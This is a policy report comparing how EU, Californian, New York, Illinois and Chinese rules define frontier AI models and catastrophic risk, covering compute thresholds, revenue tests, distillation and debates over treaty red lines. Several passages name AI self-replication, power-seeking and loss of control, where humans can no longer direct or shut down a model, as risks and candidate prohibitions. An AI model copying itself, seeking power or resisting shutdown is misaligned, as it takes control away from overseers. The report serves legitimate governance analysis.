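# Domestic legal definitions of frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and what they show about whether a treaty could define them

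## The question and the laws in brief

AI red lines are proposed international prohibitions on particular uses or behaviours of artificial intelligence, such as giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. A treaty on red lines would need to specify exactly what it forbids, and sceptics doubt that anyone can define the key terms. Supporters usually answer that lawmakers have already begun to do so. Since 2024 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have defined in law which AI models are the most capable and which harms are the gravest. China covers some of the same ground through laws, administrative rules and voluntary frameworks. People disagree about whether these domestic texts show that a treaty could define the same things.

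### Who thinks red lines are definable, and who doubts it

The best-supported campaign for a treaty is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, run by two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. They launched it in September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly, and more than 300 prominent people have signed, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signatories want governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. The organisers say this does not mean starting from scratch. They cite the EU AI Act's list of banned applications, a UNESCO recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance, the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the pledges AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Their answer is partly tactical. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda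 on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, treats it as essential to show diplomats that "we are not starting from scratch".

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, published that September on the OECD's AI policy site, makes the same case more fully. It counts the EU AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and China's AI Safety Governance Framework as early red lines, but concedes that such efforts are "not always supported by clear definitions". It also describes a drafting method in which policymakers describe one behaviour that is plainly acceptable and another that is plainly not, then work through cases until the grey area between them is negligible. The method suits self-replication fairly well, because someone can identify when an AI system has copied itself without permission, but it suits "power-seeking" badly, because a system may acquire more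 computing power for an innocent reason, such as finishing a job its user gave it. The post's candidate wording for power-seeking is an action that leaves the system with "substantially greater capability" to achieve goals in future, but policymakers would still have to define "substantially".

The campaign's organisers endorse no specific red line and leave definitions to future "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". When an online critic asked what the lines were, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the two lead organisers, replied that the exact wording is "pretty finicky" and has to come out of a negotiation, and that "even within the core team, we were too unsure about the specific wording". The organisers' position is therefore that negotiators could define red lines, given time and expert help, which is more modest and much easier to defend than the claim that legislatures have already defined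 them.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made the sceptics' objection in a late-2025 debate that Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. The debate was about a narrower proposal than the Global Call, a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If you want a law, Ball said, "you are going to have to define superintelligence in a statute", and the definition will "end up banning many things that we would want". He imagined a system that has largely solved mathematics, outdoes every lawyer at legal reasoning and speeds up AI research, but poses none of the dangers Tegmark fears. A ban that defined superintelligence by superhuman performance would outlaw that system.

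Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, replied that the law could leave the word out: "I don't think it requires defining superintelligence at all." He would regulate AI the way governments regulate medicines. Lawmakers would name the unacceptable harms, and each company would have to persuade independent experts that its system is unlikely enough to cause them. His example was thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. A rule against medicines that cause babies to be born without limbs would have been foolish, he argued, because the next drug might damage the kidneys instead, whereas clinical trials catch both kinds of harm.

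Ball objected that aviation regulators never ask a manufacturer to prove that a plane will not crash. They check specific statements about its parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine, and it is unclear what the equivalent statements would be for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark's proposal removes the need for one very difficult definition, but the regulator and its experts, rather than the statute, would have to define which harms count and how small the risk must be.

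Another worry is that precision makes a red line less effective. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study whose participants split over whether red lines are a good idea, one researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. Drafters can always find something to count, but it may have little to do with the danger. Advocates still need red lines to be concrete. An article for the World Economic Forum (2025) listed clarity as the first property of a good red line, meaning that the prohibited behaviour should be well defined and measurable. Most proposed thresholds fall short of that standard. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a technical workshop, describes them as "largely qualitative and/or capability-based".

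Some of the most useful evidence of difficulty comes from the campaign's own side. In December 2025 The Future Society brought 76 experts together to discuss red lines, and its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) lists the obstacles they raised. They thought it would be hard to decide what should count as "material" manipulation. They also expected any limit on AI self-improvement to look arbitrary, because the process is continuous and has already begun. Red lines on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons looked more promising because treaties already prohibit or restrict these weapons, and several participants preferred extending those treaties to drafting anything new.

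Few legislatures have defined frontier AI or catastrophic risk in law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that prohibitions in those jurisdictions mostly concern how people use general-purpose AI, and seldom what it can do. It concludes that treaty negotiators would struggle to find national practice to draw on for the potentially gravest harms. The laws of the EU and three American states are exceptions, so they are worth reading closely but are a limited basis for generalising.

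James Lewis doubts that an agreement is possible, for reasons that have little to do with drafting. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), he argues that an agreement needs a shared perception of the threat, and that China and Russia appear unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States. In conventional arms talks, he writes, China took care to propose "thresholds that covered US weapons but not Chinese ones", though those thresholds may have been clearly defined. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy is more hopeful. Its *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that the major powers are starting to converge on the most catastrophic risks. Both could be right, since two governments can fear the same disaster and still disagree about where to set the thresholds.

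### Three meanings of "definable"

Ball, Segerie and Lewis are each worried about a different problem that could be called definability. The word has at least three meanings, which this report separates only to sort the evidence. None of the people quoted above divides it this way. Noise in a block of flats gives an everyday example of each meaning.

1. **The term can be written into law.** A landlord can put a ban on "excessive noise" into the lease this afternoon, and it will bind the tenants.
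2. **Different readers applying the term reach the same result.** "Excessive noise" fails here, because the drummer on the second floor and the nurse who sleeps below him after night shifts will not agree on what is excessive. "Forty decibels at the bedroom wall" passes, because anyone with a working meter gets the same reading.
3. **Parties with opposed interests can agree on it.** The drummer and the nurse can both read the meter and still never settle on forty, since every decibel costs one of them something.

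A statute proves that a term can be written into law. It is weak evidence that two regulators, let alone two rival governments, would apply the term the same way. It is hardly any evidence that states with opposed interests would accept the definition, because a legislature can outvote people who object, but a treaty conference cannot bind a state that refuses to join.

States can also agree on a principle before defining it. According to the US government, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. The vagueness may well have helped the two rivals agree, but the principle would be harder to apply consistently. The experts convened by The Future Society warned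 that outsiders will always find it hard to tell whether a human overseer is making a decision or merely "rubber-stamping" an AI system's recommendation.

### Foundation models, training compute and FLOP

The laws share a few technical terms. A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on a broad range of data so that it can produce many kinds of output and adapt to many tasks. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are foundation models, but a program that only reads number plates is not one. The EU AI Act uses a closely related term, "general-purpose AI model".

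Training is the process that gives a model its abilities. A model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text or other data, compares the model's predictions with what comes next, and adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes.

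The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication, say, of two numbers that may have a decimal point. (FLOP per second is something else, the speed of a machine.) Engineers estimate the total for a language model with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out the correction. A model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and any later rounds of training add to that. A laptop that performs a trillion operations a second would need more than a million years to do that many.

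That example would fall between the two thresholds in force, the EU's 10^25 and the American states' 10^26. All four laws use training compute as a measurable proxy for dangerous capability, which is what lawmakers care about. The interviewed researcher's complaint about concreteness applies fully to proxies.

### The laws and their status in December 2026

**European Union.** The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies in every member state without further national legislation. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The current text is the consolidated version of 27 July 2026, which includes the Digital Omnibus amendments. The Act calls the most capable models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model is in this category if it has "high impact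 capabilities", which the Act presumes above the compute threshold, or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The banned applications that the Global Call's organisers cite are in a separate chapter on prohibited practices.

**California.** Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and is the only one of the three state laws in operation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way for lawmakers to avoid the risks of both acting early, which may entrench bad policy, and waiting, which may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose it, so that officials can check their claims and learn from what they disclose.

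**New York.** The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has had two versions, which are often confused. The legislature passed the first in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes to be made in a separate bill. She signed that bill, which replaced the act's text, on 27 March 2026. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley, shows that it adopts the compute and revenue thresholds and much of the language of California's law. The OECD site's post counted the earlier version as a red line.

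**Illinois.** Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though some of the heavier duties start a year later, including an annual audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other states requires. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) finds that the act otherwise generally tracks the California and New York laws. Its comparison lists New York's threshold for catastrophic risk as 100 people, but that figure comes from the version of the law that Hochul had replaced three months earlier.

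The three state laws use the term "frontier model" for a foundation model above their compute threshold, and "catastrophic risk" for a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or very large property damage caused in certain ways. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), groups them as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Because New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from California, their shared wording is closer to one piece of evidence than to three. The federal government, which would have to negotiate any treaty, has not agreed to that wording, and the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind.

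**China.** No Chinese statute appears to define the term "catastrophic risk". China's AI instruments differ in legal force. The national legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, with effect from January 2026, to add a provision on AI. Below that law are binding administrative rules, including interim measures on generative AI services that have applied since August 2023. The AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024 and revised in 2025, describes severe risks at greater length, but it is non-binding guidance. The post on the OECD site acknowledges this but argues that some of the binding rules already work as prohibitions, because providers must show that their models will not produce banned content.

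## Which models count as frontier models: training compute and revenue thresholds

The EU has two compute thresholds, one in the AI Act and a lower one in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The three American states use the same figure, which comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Threshold | Where it applies | What happens above it |
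|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP, if the model generates language, or makes images or video from text | EU (guidelines) | The Commission normally treats the model as general-purpose |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU (AI Act) | The law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, and so systemic risk |
| 10^26 operations | California, New York, Illinois | The model is a frontier model |
| $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | California, New York, Illinois | The frontier developer is a large one and has extra duties |

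### How the EU decides

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Companies cannot easily test a model against that definition, and the Commission decided that it could not list the tasks. Its guidelines use training compute instead, because companies can estimate it fairly easily. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission checked this figure against eight unnamed models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

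The 10^23 FLOP figure is only a guide. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP produces text, but the Commission will not treat it as general-purpose if it does nothing else well. A chess program trained with the same compute is also excluded because it generates no language or pictures. A model below 10^23 can still count if it is exceptionally versatile. The guidelines do not bind companies, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

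Providers, the Act's term for companies that put a model on the market, have further duties for general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that they will. Companies allocate computing power well before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before they start. They must also keep counting afterwards, because the Commission treats later training by the same provider as part of the same model's life. A model that was at 9 × 10^24 FLOP on release can therefore cross the threshold a year later.

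A provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk, for example by using benchmark results to show that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. It cannot argue that its safeguards have removed the danger, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as evidence of its absence. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact. The EU's legal test is therefore a model's capability, and the compute threshold mostly determines who bears the burden of proof.

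### How the American states decide

California's threshold is ten times higher. A foundation model is a frontier model if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Integer operations count, so a developer cannot get under the threshold by training in whole numbers. The threshold is also much less flexible, because a developer cannot exempt a model above it by showing that the model is weak, and officials cannot add a smaller model that looks dangerous.

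The California Legislature included the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" in the compute total, but did not define "material". Fine-tuning is extra training on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a good score.

The revenue test determines which frontier developers count as large, not which models count as frontier models. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only a large frontier developer must also publish a frontier AI framework and summaries of its risk assessments. Revenue includes that of affiliates, so a small laboratory owned by a conglomerate will usually be a large frontier developer. A start-up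 that has raised several billion dollars, spent it on training and sold nothing will not be. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies "behind the frontier", but the test also spares such a start-up the additional duties, even if it is well ahead of the frontier.

The laws also differ in when and where they apply. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. The EU's duties apply to models placed on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The Commission interprets this to include a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a product it offers to others. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts universities' academic research.

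The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the original model has systemic risk and the company can neither find out nor estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

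California's wording is less clear. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it for an afternoon. The result seems to be a frontier model, since the count includes the original training run. But the act defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and this company has used almost none. It is probably not a frontier developer, so the fine-tuned version would be a frontier model without one.

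### Working out the number

In symbols, the rule of thumb for training compute is:

C ≈ 6ND

N stands for parameters and D for training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A more detailed calculation by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Commission's research centre, gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the shortcut is only slightly off. On either figure the law covers the model in Brussels and not in Sacramento. (Because the model was on the market before August 2025, Meta has until August 2027 to comply with the EU's rules.)

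Reinforcement learning can determine whether a model counts as a frontier model in California, because the law adds the compute used for it to the compute used for pre-training, the long initial run on general data. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, neither stage alone reaches the 10^26 threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds it.

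For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, a design called mixture of experts, Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters in the formula. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any given token, and is trained on 20 trillion tokens of text. Counting the active parameters gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Someone who mistakenly counted all trillion would get 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and conclude that California's law applied.

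Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the European Commission's examples, training a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, and the Commission assumes that training achieved half of that, which gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

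In 23 comparisons, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommended that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean. The Commission instead lets a provider choose its method, as long as the provider judges the result accurate to within 30%. California specifies neither a method nor a margin of error. If a hardware estimate for the model with 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning were lower by a factor of 1.4, the model's total would be about 7.9 × 10^25 and it would no longer be a frontier model. Training compute still does well on the second meaning of "definable", that different readers reach the same result. The thresholds are a factor of ten apart and most models are not close to either, though readers can disagree about the ones that are.

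They can also disagree about which operations to count. The Commission's general rule is that providers should include all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. That includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which is training material produced by an AI model, even if the developer discards some of it. Suppose a model generates 100 answers of equal length and the developer trains it on the best ten. Generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on one takes about 6N, so generating the answers takes more than three times as much compute as the training. A developer who counted only the training would report less than a quarter of the total.

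The gap can be far wider. By Erben and colleagues' figures, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used more than 500 times as many operations to generate each move as to learn from it.

The Commission lets providers exclude safety testing, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning, from their training compute. They can also exclude the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data, since it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. The California and New York laws have no such list of exclusions. They mention reinforcement learning but not synthetic data, so a developer has to decide for itself whether to count the compute used to generate drafts it then discarded.

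### New York's repealed cost tests

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required a model to have used more than 10^26 operations in training and to have a "compute cost" above $100 million to count as a frontier model. Compute cost meant the developer's reasonable assessment of what the final training run would cost at average published US cloud computing prices when training began, rather than what the developer had paid.

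The outcome depended heavily on those prices. An H100 chip that achieves about 40% of its peak speed performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A run just over the compute threshold would therefore take:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

The law applies to that run only if cloud companies charge more than about $1.44 an hour for each chip. The same model would be covered at $2 an hour, when the run costs $139 million, but not at $1.40, when it costs $97 million.

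These illustrative prices show how the test would have changed. At 72 cents an hour, training a model would have taken 2 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million. A drafter might want a test that changes this way, because the law would keep covering the best-funded developers without being amended. But two companies could train identical models six months apart and only one of them would have any duties.

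The same act also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model with the help of a larger one, usually on its outputs. The smaller model gains much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. The act counted a distilled model as a frontier model if the larger model had met the main test and the distilled model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. At $2 a chip-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so the act covered distilled models with less than 4% of the compute that the main test required.

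Officials would have struggled to apply the distillation rule. The New York State Senate defined distillation as training a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities" but did not specify how similar they had to be. A company that distilled a rival's model by sending it millions of questions might also not know whether the rival had spent more than $100 million on training.

Legislators dropped both tests before they took effect. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) kept the 10^26 figure but changed which developers have the heaviest duties. Those duties were to fall on companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. They now fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which narrows the group, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary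 by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

New York and California now have no special rule for distilled models, and the parent model's training compute probably does not count towards the distilled model's total. The EU guidelines explicitly exclude it. Providers in the EU must count the compute used to generate private training data with the parent model, but this is usually far less than the compute used to train the parent.

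### The case against compute as a proxy

Like distillation, more efficient algorithms can make a model very capable without pushing it past a compute threshold, and researchers keep finding them. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to answer 80% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Erben and colleagues recount that in 2023 researchers raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45% to 68% with extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. Small models still lacked the larger ones' flexibility across subjects, so compute still mattered, but a developer could add a particular skill with very little extra compute.

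Developers have also shifted some of their compute to the later stages of training. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta used only about 1% as much compute to fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B as to pre-train it. For R1, a reasoning model released in early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for later training, which produced a disproportionately large improvement. The American laws include this training in their totals but count every operation equally, even though an operation used to teach a model to reason may add far more capability than one used in pre-training.

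Training compute does not include the computing used for inference, which means running a finished model. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 get better answers by working through a problem at length before they reply, and this happens after training. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations therefore stays below California's threshold however much computing its developer uses for each answer.

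Compute predicts some kinds of performance much better than others. More pre-training compute reliably makes a model better at predicting text. But Erben and colleagues report that after developers train a model further, compute correlates only weakly with its average score across many tests and does not reliably predict its performance on any individual task. This is a problem for laws about catastrophic risk, because the dangers that worry legislators, such as expert help with a biological weapon, depend on particular skills.

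A threshold can also change what companies build, because any definition of training compute gives developers a reason to prefer designs that keep the official count low. Erben and colleagues expect regulators to have to revisit the definition often. The EU's treatment of distillation is an obvious candidate for revision. A company that wants a capable model below 10^25 FLOP could train a very large model, keep it off the market and sell only a model distilled from it. The Commission could still designate the distilled model, but only after recognizing how capable it was.

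### What a proxy needs to do

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these points but reply that a threshold only has to select which models deserve a closer look. Similarly, a tax office can audit everyone who earns more than a million pounds without assuming that they all cheat. Erben and colleagues, who set out many of the objections themselves, recommend using compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of ability.

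Compute is a practical threshold because a company can estimate it before training a model, while tests of the model itself have to wait until after training. Outsiders can partly check it without seeing the model, for example by asking the cloud company that rented out the chips. Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so the duties tend to fall on companies that can afford them.

The reply is convincing about harmless models that exceed a threshold, because their developers only have to do some paperwork and, in the EU, can contest the classification. It is much less convincing about models that a threshold misses, because nobody examines them unless the law has another way to cover them. In the EU, the Commission can designate such models. California has no equivalent, and its legislature conceded in the act's findings that models from smaller companies "may pose significant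 catastrophic risk" in the future and that more legislation might then be needed.

Supporters of the reply also have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold over time. A regulator who wants to cover only the leading 10 or 20 models must raise it as training runs grow. If the aim is to cover every model with a given dangerous ability, the regulator must lower it as algorithms improve, and would soon be supervising a very large number of models. Between 2018 and 2024, the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold each year. At that pace, the tenfold gap between the EU's threshold and the American one equals about a year and a half of growth.

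Erben and colleagues favour focusing on the leading models. They recommend raising the EU's training compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the lower figure would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They also recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year.

### Who can change the thresholds

Only the California Legislature can change the thresholds, and it would have to pass a new law to do so. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "catastrophic risk". The department has to consider whether a company could tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders could verify the result. These criteria favour compute over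 any direct test of capability, because a company could not test a model's capability before training it. If Congress or a federal agency adopts a definition, the department must align with it as far as the act's purposes allow.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will implement the state's law and can write rules. Morrison Foerster calls this authority broad, and the office could probably use it to explain how developers should count synthetic data. The New York State Senate's text allows rules that "implement" the act and rules that add reporting or publication requirements, but it doesn't expressly let the office change the 10^26 threshold. From January 2028 the office must publish an annual report, in which it can recommend that the legislature amend the law.

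On paper, the EU has the fastest procedure for updating its thresholds. According to the AI Act Service Desk's text, Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend them by delegated act when necessary to make them "reflect the state of the art". A delegated act is secondary legislation that the Commission can adopt without reopening the AI Act, though the European Parliament and the member states can object. The Commission can also use this procedure to add benchmarks and other indicators, which would make the EU's definition less dependent on compute.

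The Commission has been slow to use this power. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), published by the news service MLex, reported that in July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief member states on an update. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their companies, and Yoshua Bengio, a signatory of the Global Call, also supported a revision. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that nine months later the Commission had still not committed to a revision, although tens of models looked likely to pass 10^25 within months.

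The Digital Omnibus amendments did not change the threshold, which was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. As of December, the Commission did not appear to have adopted a delegated act to change it. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, so it started enforcement with a threshold that dates from 2023. New York's legislators had no special updating procedure, but they used an ordinary bill to replace their cost tests about three months after the governor signed the original act.

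## How the laws describe dangerous capabilities

Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for dangerous capabilities, but mostly don't say what those capabilities are. Of the four laws, the state laws come closest by referring to "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but legislators left that phrase undefined. Otherwise, EU lawmakers defined dangerous capability by comparing models with one another, and American legislators told large developers to write their own definitions.

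### The EU compares models with each other

*Article 3*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. It defines "systemic risk" as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes products other companies build on a model. Under Article 51, high-impact capabilities are enough to put a model in the systemic-risk category.

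The EU's definitions describe a model with systemic risk as about as capable as the best models, without specifying what those models can do. A regulator could apply this test at any given time by comparing models, but the definitions leave unclear whether the comparison is with one leading model or a group of them. The definition of systemic risk also contains no numbers, whether for deaths, money or probability, and EU lawmakers did not define "significant" or "at scale".

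The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) of the Code published a statement alongside it. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, but they warned that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to say that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier.

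### When the frontier moves

In its guidelines, the European Commission treats high-impact capabilities as a moving standard rather than a fixed level. When a provider contests a model's classification, officials will judge whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. If a model released in 2025 matched the best of its day, it had high-impact capabilities, but a model with identical abilities released in 2027 may not, although it could do just as much damage.

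Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, call this a "moving target problem". When better models arrive, an older one can lose its classification even though its risks and uses haven't changed. They add that if progress stalls and many models reach a similar level, it becomes unclear which ones count as the most advanced. The guidelines may slow the loss of classification for older models. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, but the guidelines describe no similar route for a model classified at release under the compute presumption.

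There is a decent case for a moving standard, because it doesn't go out of date and it directs a small regulator to the models whose abilities people understand least. But it works only if the level of capability that counts as dangerous rises as the frontier advances. If a certain level of help with a nerve agent is dangerous, it is still dangerous after ten other models can provide it, and arguably more so.

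Lawyers also disagree about what "specific" means. Hacker and colleagues set out three readings:

- **The kind of risk is new.** Only the most advanced models pose it. This would exclude most of the obvious dangers, because older models can already help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- **The level of risk is higher.** Older models may pose the same kind of risk, but the most advanced ones make it significantly worse.
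- **The capability is merely present in the most advanced models.** Writing text would qualify, so the law could cover almost anything that goes wrong with a chatbot, including false statements and discrimination.

They would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the second reading is correct. On that reading, a risk that is the same in old and new models is not systemic, however high it is.

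Hacker and colleagues disagree with the Commission on a more basic point. They argue that high-impact capabilities alone cannot put a model in the systemic-risk category, since a very capable model with near-perfect safeguards might pose no systemic risk. The Commission refuses to consider safeguards at that stage, so the two would classify such a model differently even though both have read the same few articles carefully.

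### Designation without a pass mark

When the Commission designates a model below the compute threshold, it uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the types of input and output, the results of benchmarks and other capability tests, the model's reach in the EU market, and its number of registered end-users. The Commission must consider all of them, but the Act doesn't say how much each one counts or what level is enough for designation. The only figure in the criteria measures a model's popularity, which has little to do with how dangerous it is. The Act presumes a high market impact when a model has more than 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

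Under Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, tests of a model's capabilities can cover its autonomy and the tools it has access to, and the European Commission has said that either can be decisive for models that run AI agents. The Annex also mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output. But the Commission can only designate a model as posing systemic risk if it is general-purpose, and a specialised biology model may not be. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) finds that ESM3, a protein model, meets many of the Act's criteria for systemic risk, but that the Act is ambiguous about whether biological models are general-purpose. The Commission's usual indicator of general-purpose status includes the ability to generate language, images or video, whereas ESM3 designs proteins.

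### California leaves the thresholds to developers

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer's published framework to describe its approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. These "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", but the law does not specify how many tiers to use, which capabilities to cover or how high to set the thresholds. New York and Illinois copied this approach. A developer can change its thresholds later, but it must publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

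The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing that September, records that an earlier draft of the bill defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, and that amendments folded this definition into "catastrophic risk". The committee lists this among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The absence of a separate definition is therefore poor evidence that nobody could write one, since legislators had one and gave it up during bargaining.

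They also had a positive reason to delegate. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues point out that frontier companies hold much of the technical expertise. They list how detailed the frameworks should be among the questions California still has to settle.

### The Code of Practice's list

The EU's Code delegates too, but it gives companies a list to start from. The drafters drew partly on the European Commission's *Recital 110*, explanatory text in the Act that mentions lower barriers to making weapons, offensive hacking, problems of control, and models that copy themselves. The European Commission's final text names four risks that every signatory must assess:

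- **CBRN weapons.** The model could enable attacks or accidents, for example by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or greatly increasing the harm they could do.
- **Loss of control.** The Code describes this as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The state laws use the phrase without defining it.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure.
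- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could enable the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers.

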